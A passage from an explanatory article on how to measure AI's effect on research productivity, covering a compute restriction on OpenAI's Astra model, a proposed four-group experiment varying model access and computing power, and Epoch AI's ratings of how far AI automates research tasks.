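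OpenAI also had an accidental test of how much computing power matters. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59%. Increased use on other models made up for about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had many other experiments waiting, as one would expect if computing power were scarce. But a company that has already paid for its chips will run almost anything on them rather than leave them idle, so those experiments may not have been worth much.

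Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing data on these questions are shaky and that deliberate experiments are now the best way to improve them. One such experiment would take similar research teams and give some a newer AI model, some twice the computing power, some both and some neither. The table shows each group's expected research effort relative to the teams that get neither. The estimates use the formula for combining researchers and equipment, where σ measures how easily one replaces the other, and assume that an effective new model would double what researchers get done.

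| | Newer AI only | Twice the computing power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help has no effect (σ = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| AI help works and can replace computing power (σ = 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| AI help works only with more computing power (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A test that changed only the AI model would find no benefit in either the top or the bottom row, so it could not distinguish useless help from help that requires more computing power. A laboratory that ran only this test might wrongly conclude that better AI makes no difference. Results from teams that get both the better model and more computing power would distinguish the two cases.

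Rising difficulty affects all four groups equally, since they work at the same time on similar problems. If the teams with newer AI progressed 1.4 times as fast but the laboratory's index stayed on its earlier trend, then help from AI was offsetting either harder problems or slower growth in the other inputs.

An easier measure would be the share of research tasks that still need a person. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings every few months would show whether AI is starting to automate the hardest tasks or only getting better at the ones it could already do. However, the ratings are judgements, and the tests that inform such judgements are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant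 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A chip maker could run the four-group experiment with test wafers in place of computing power. It would take much longer, because each round of wafers spends weeks or months in the factory, whereas METR's participants could see within hours whether their program ran faster.
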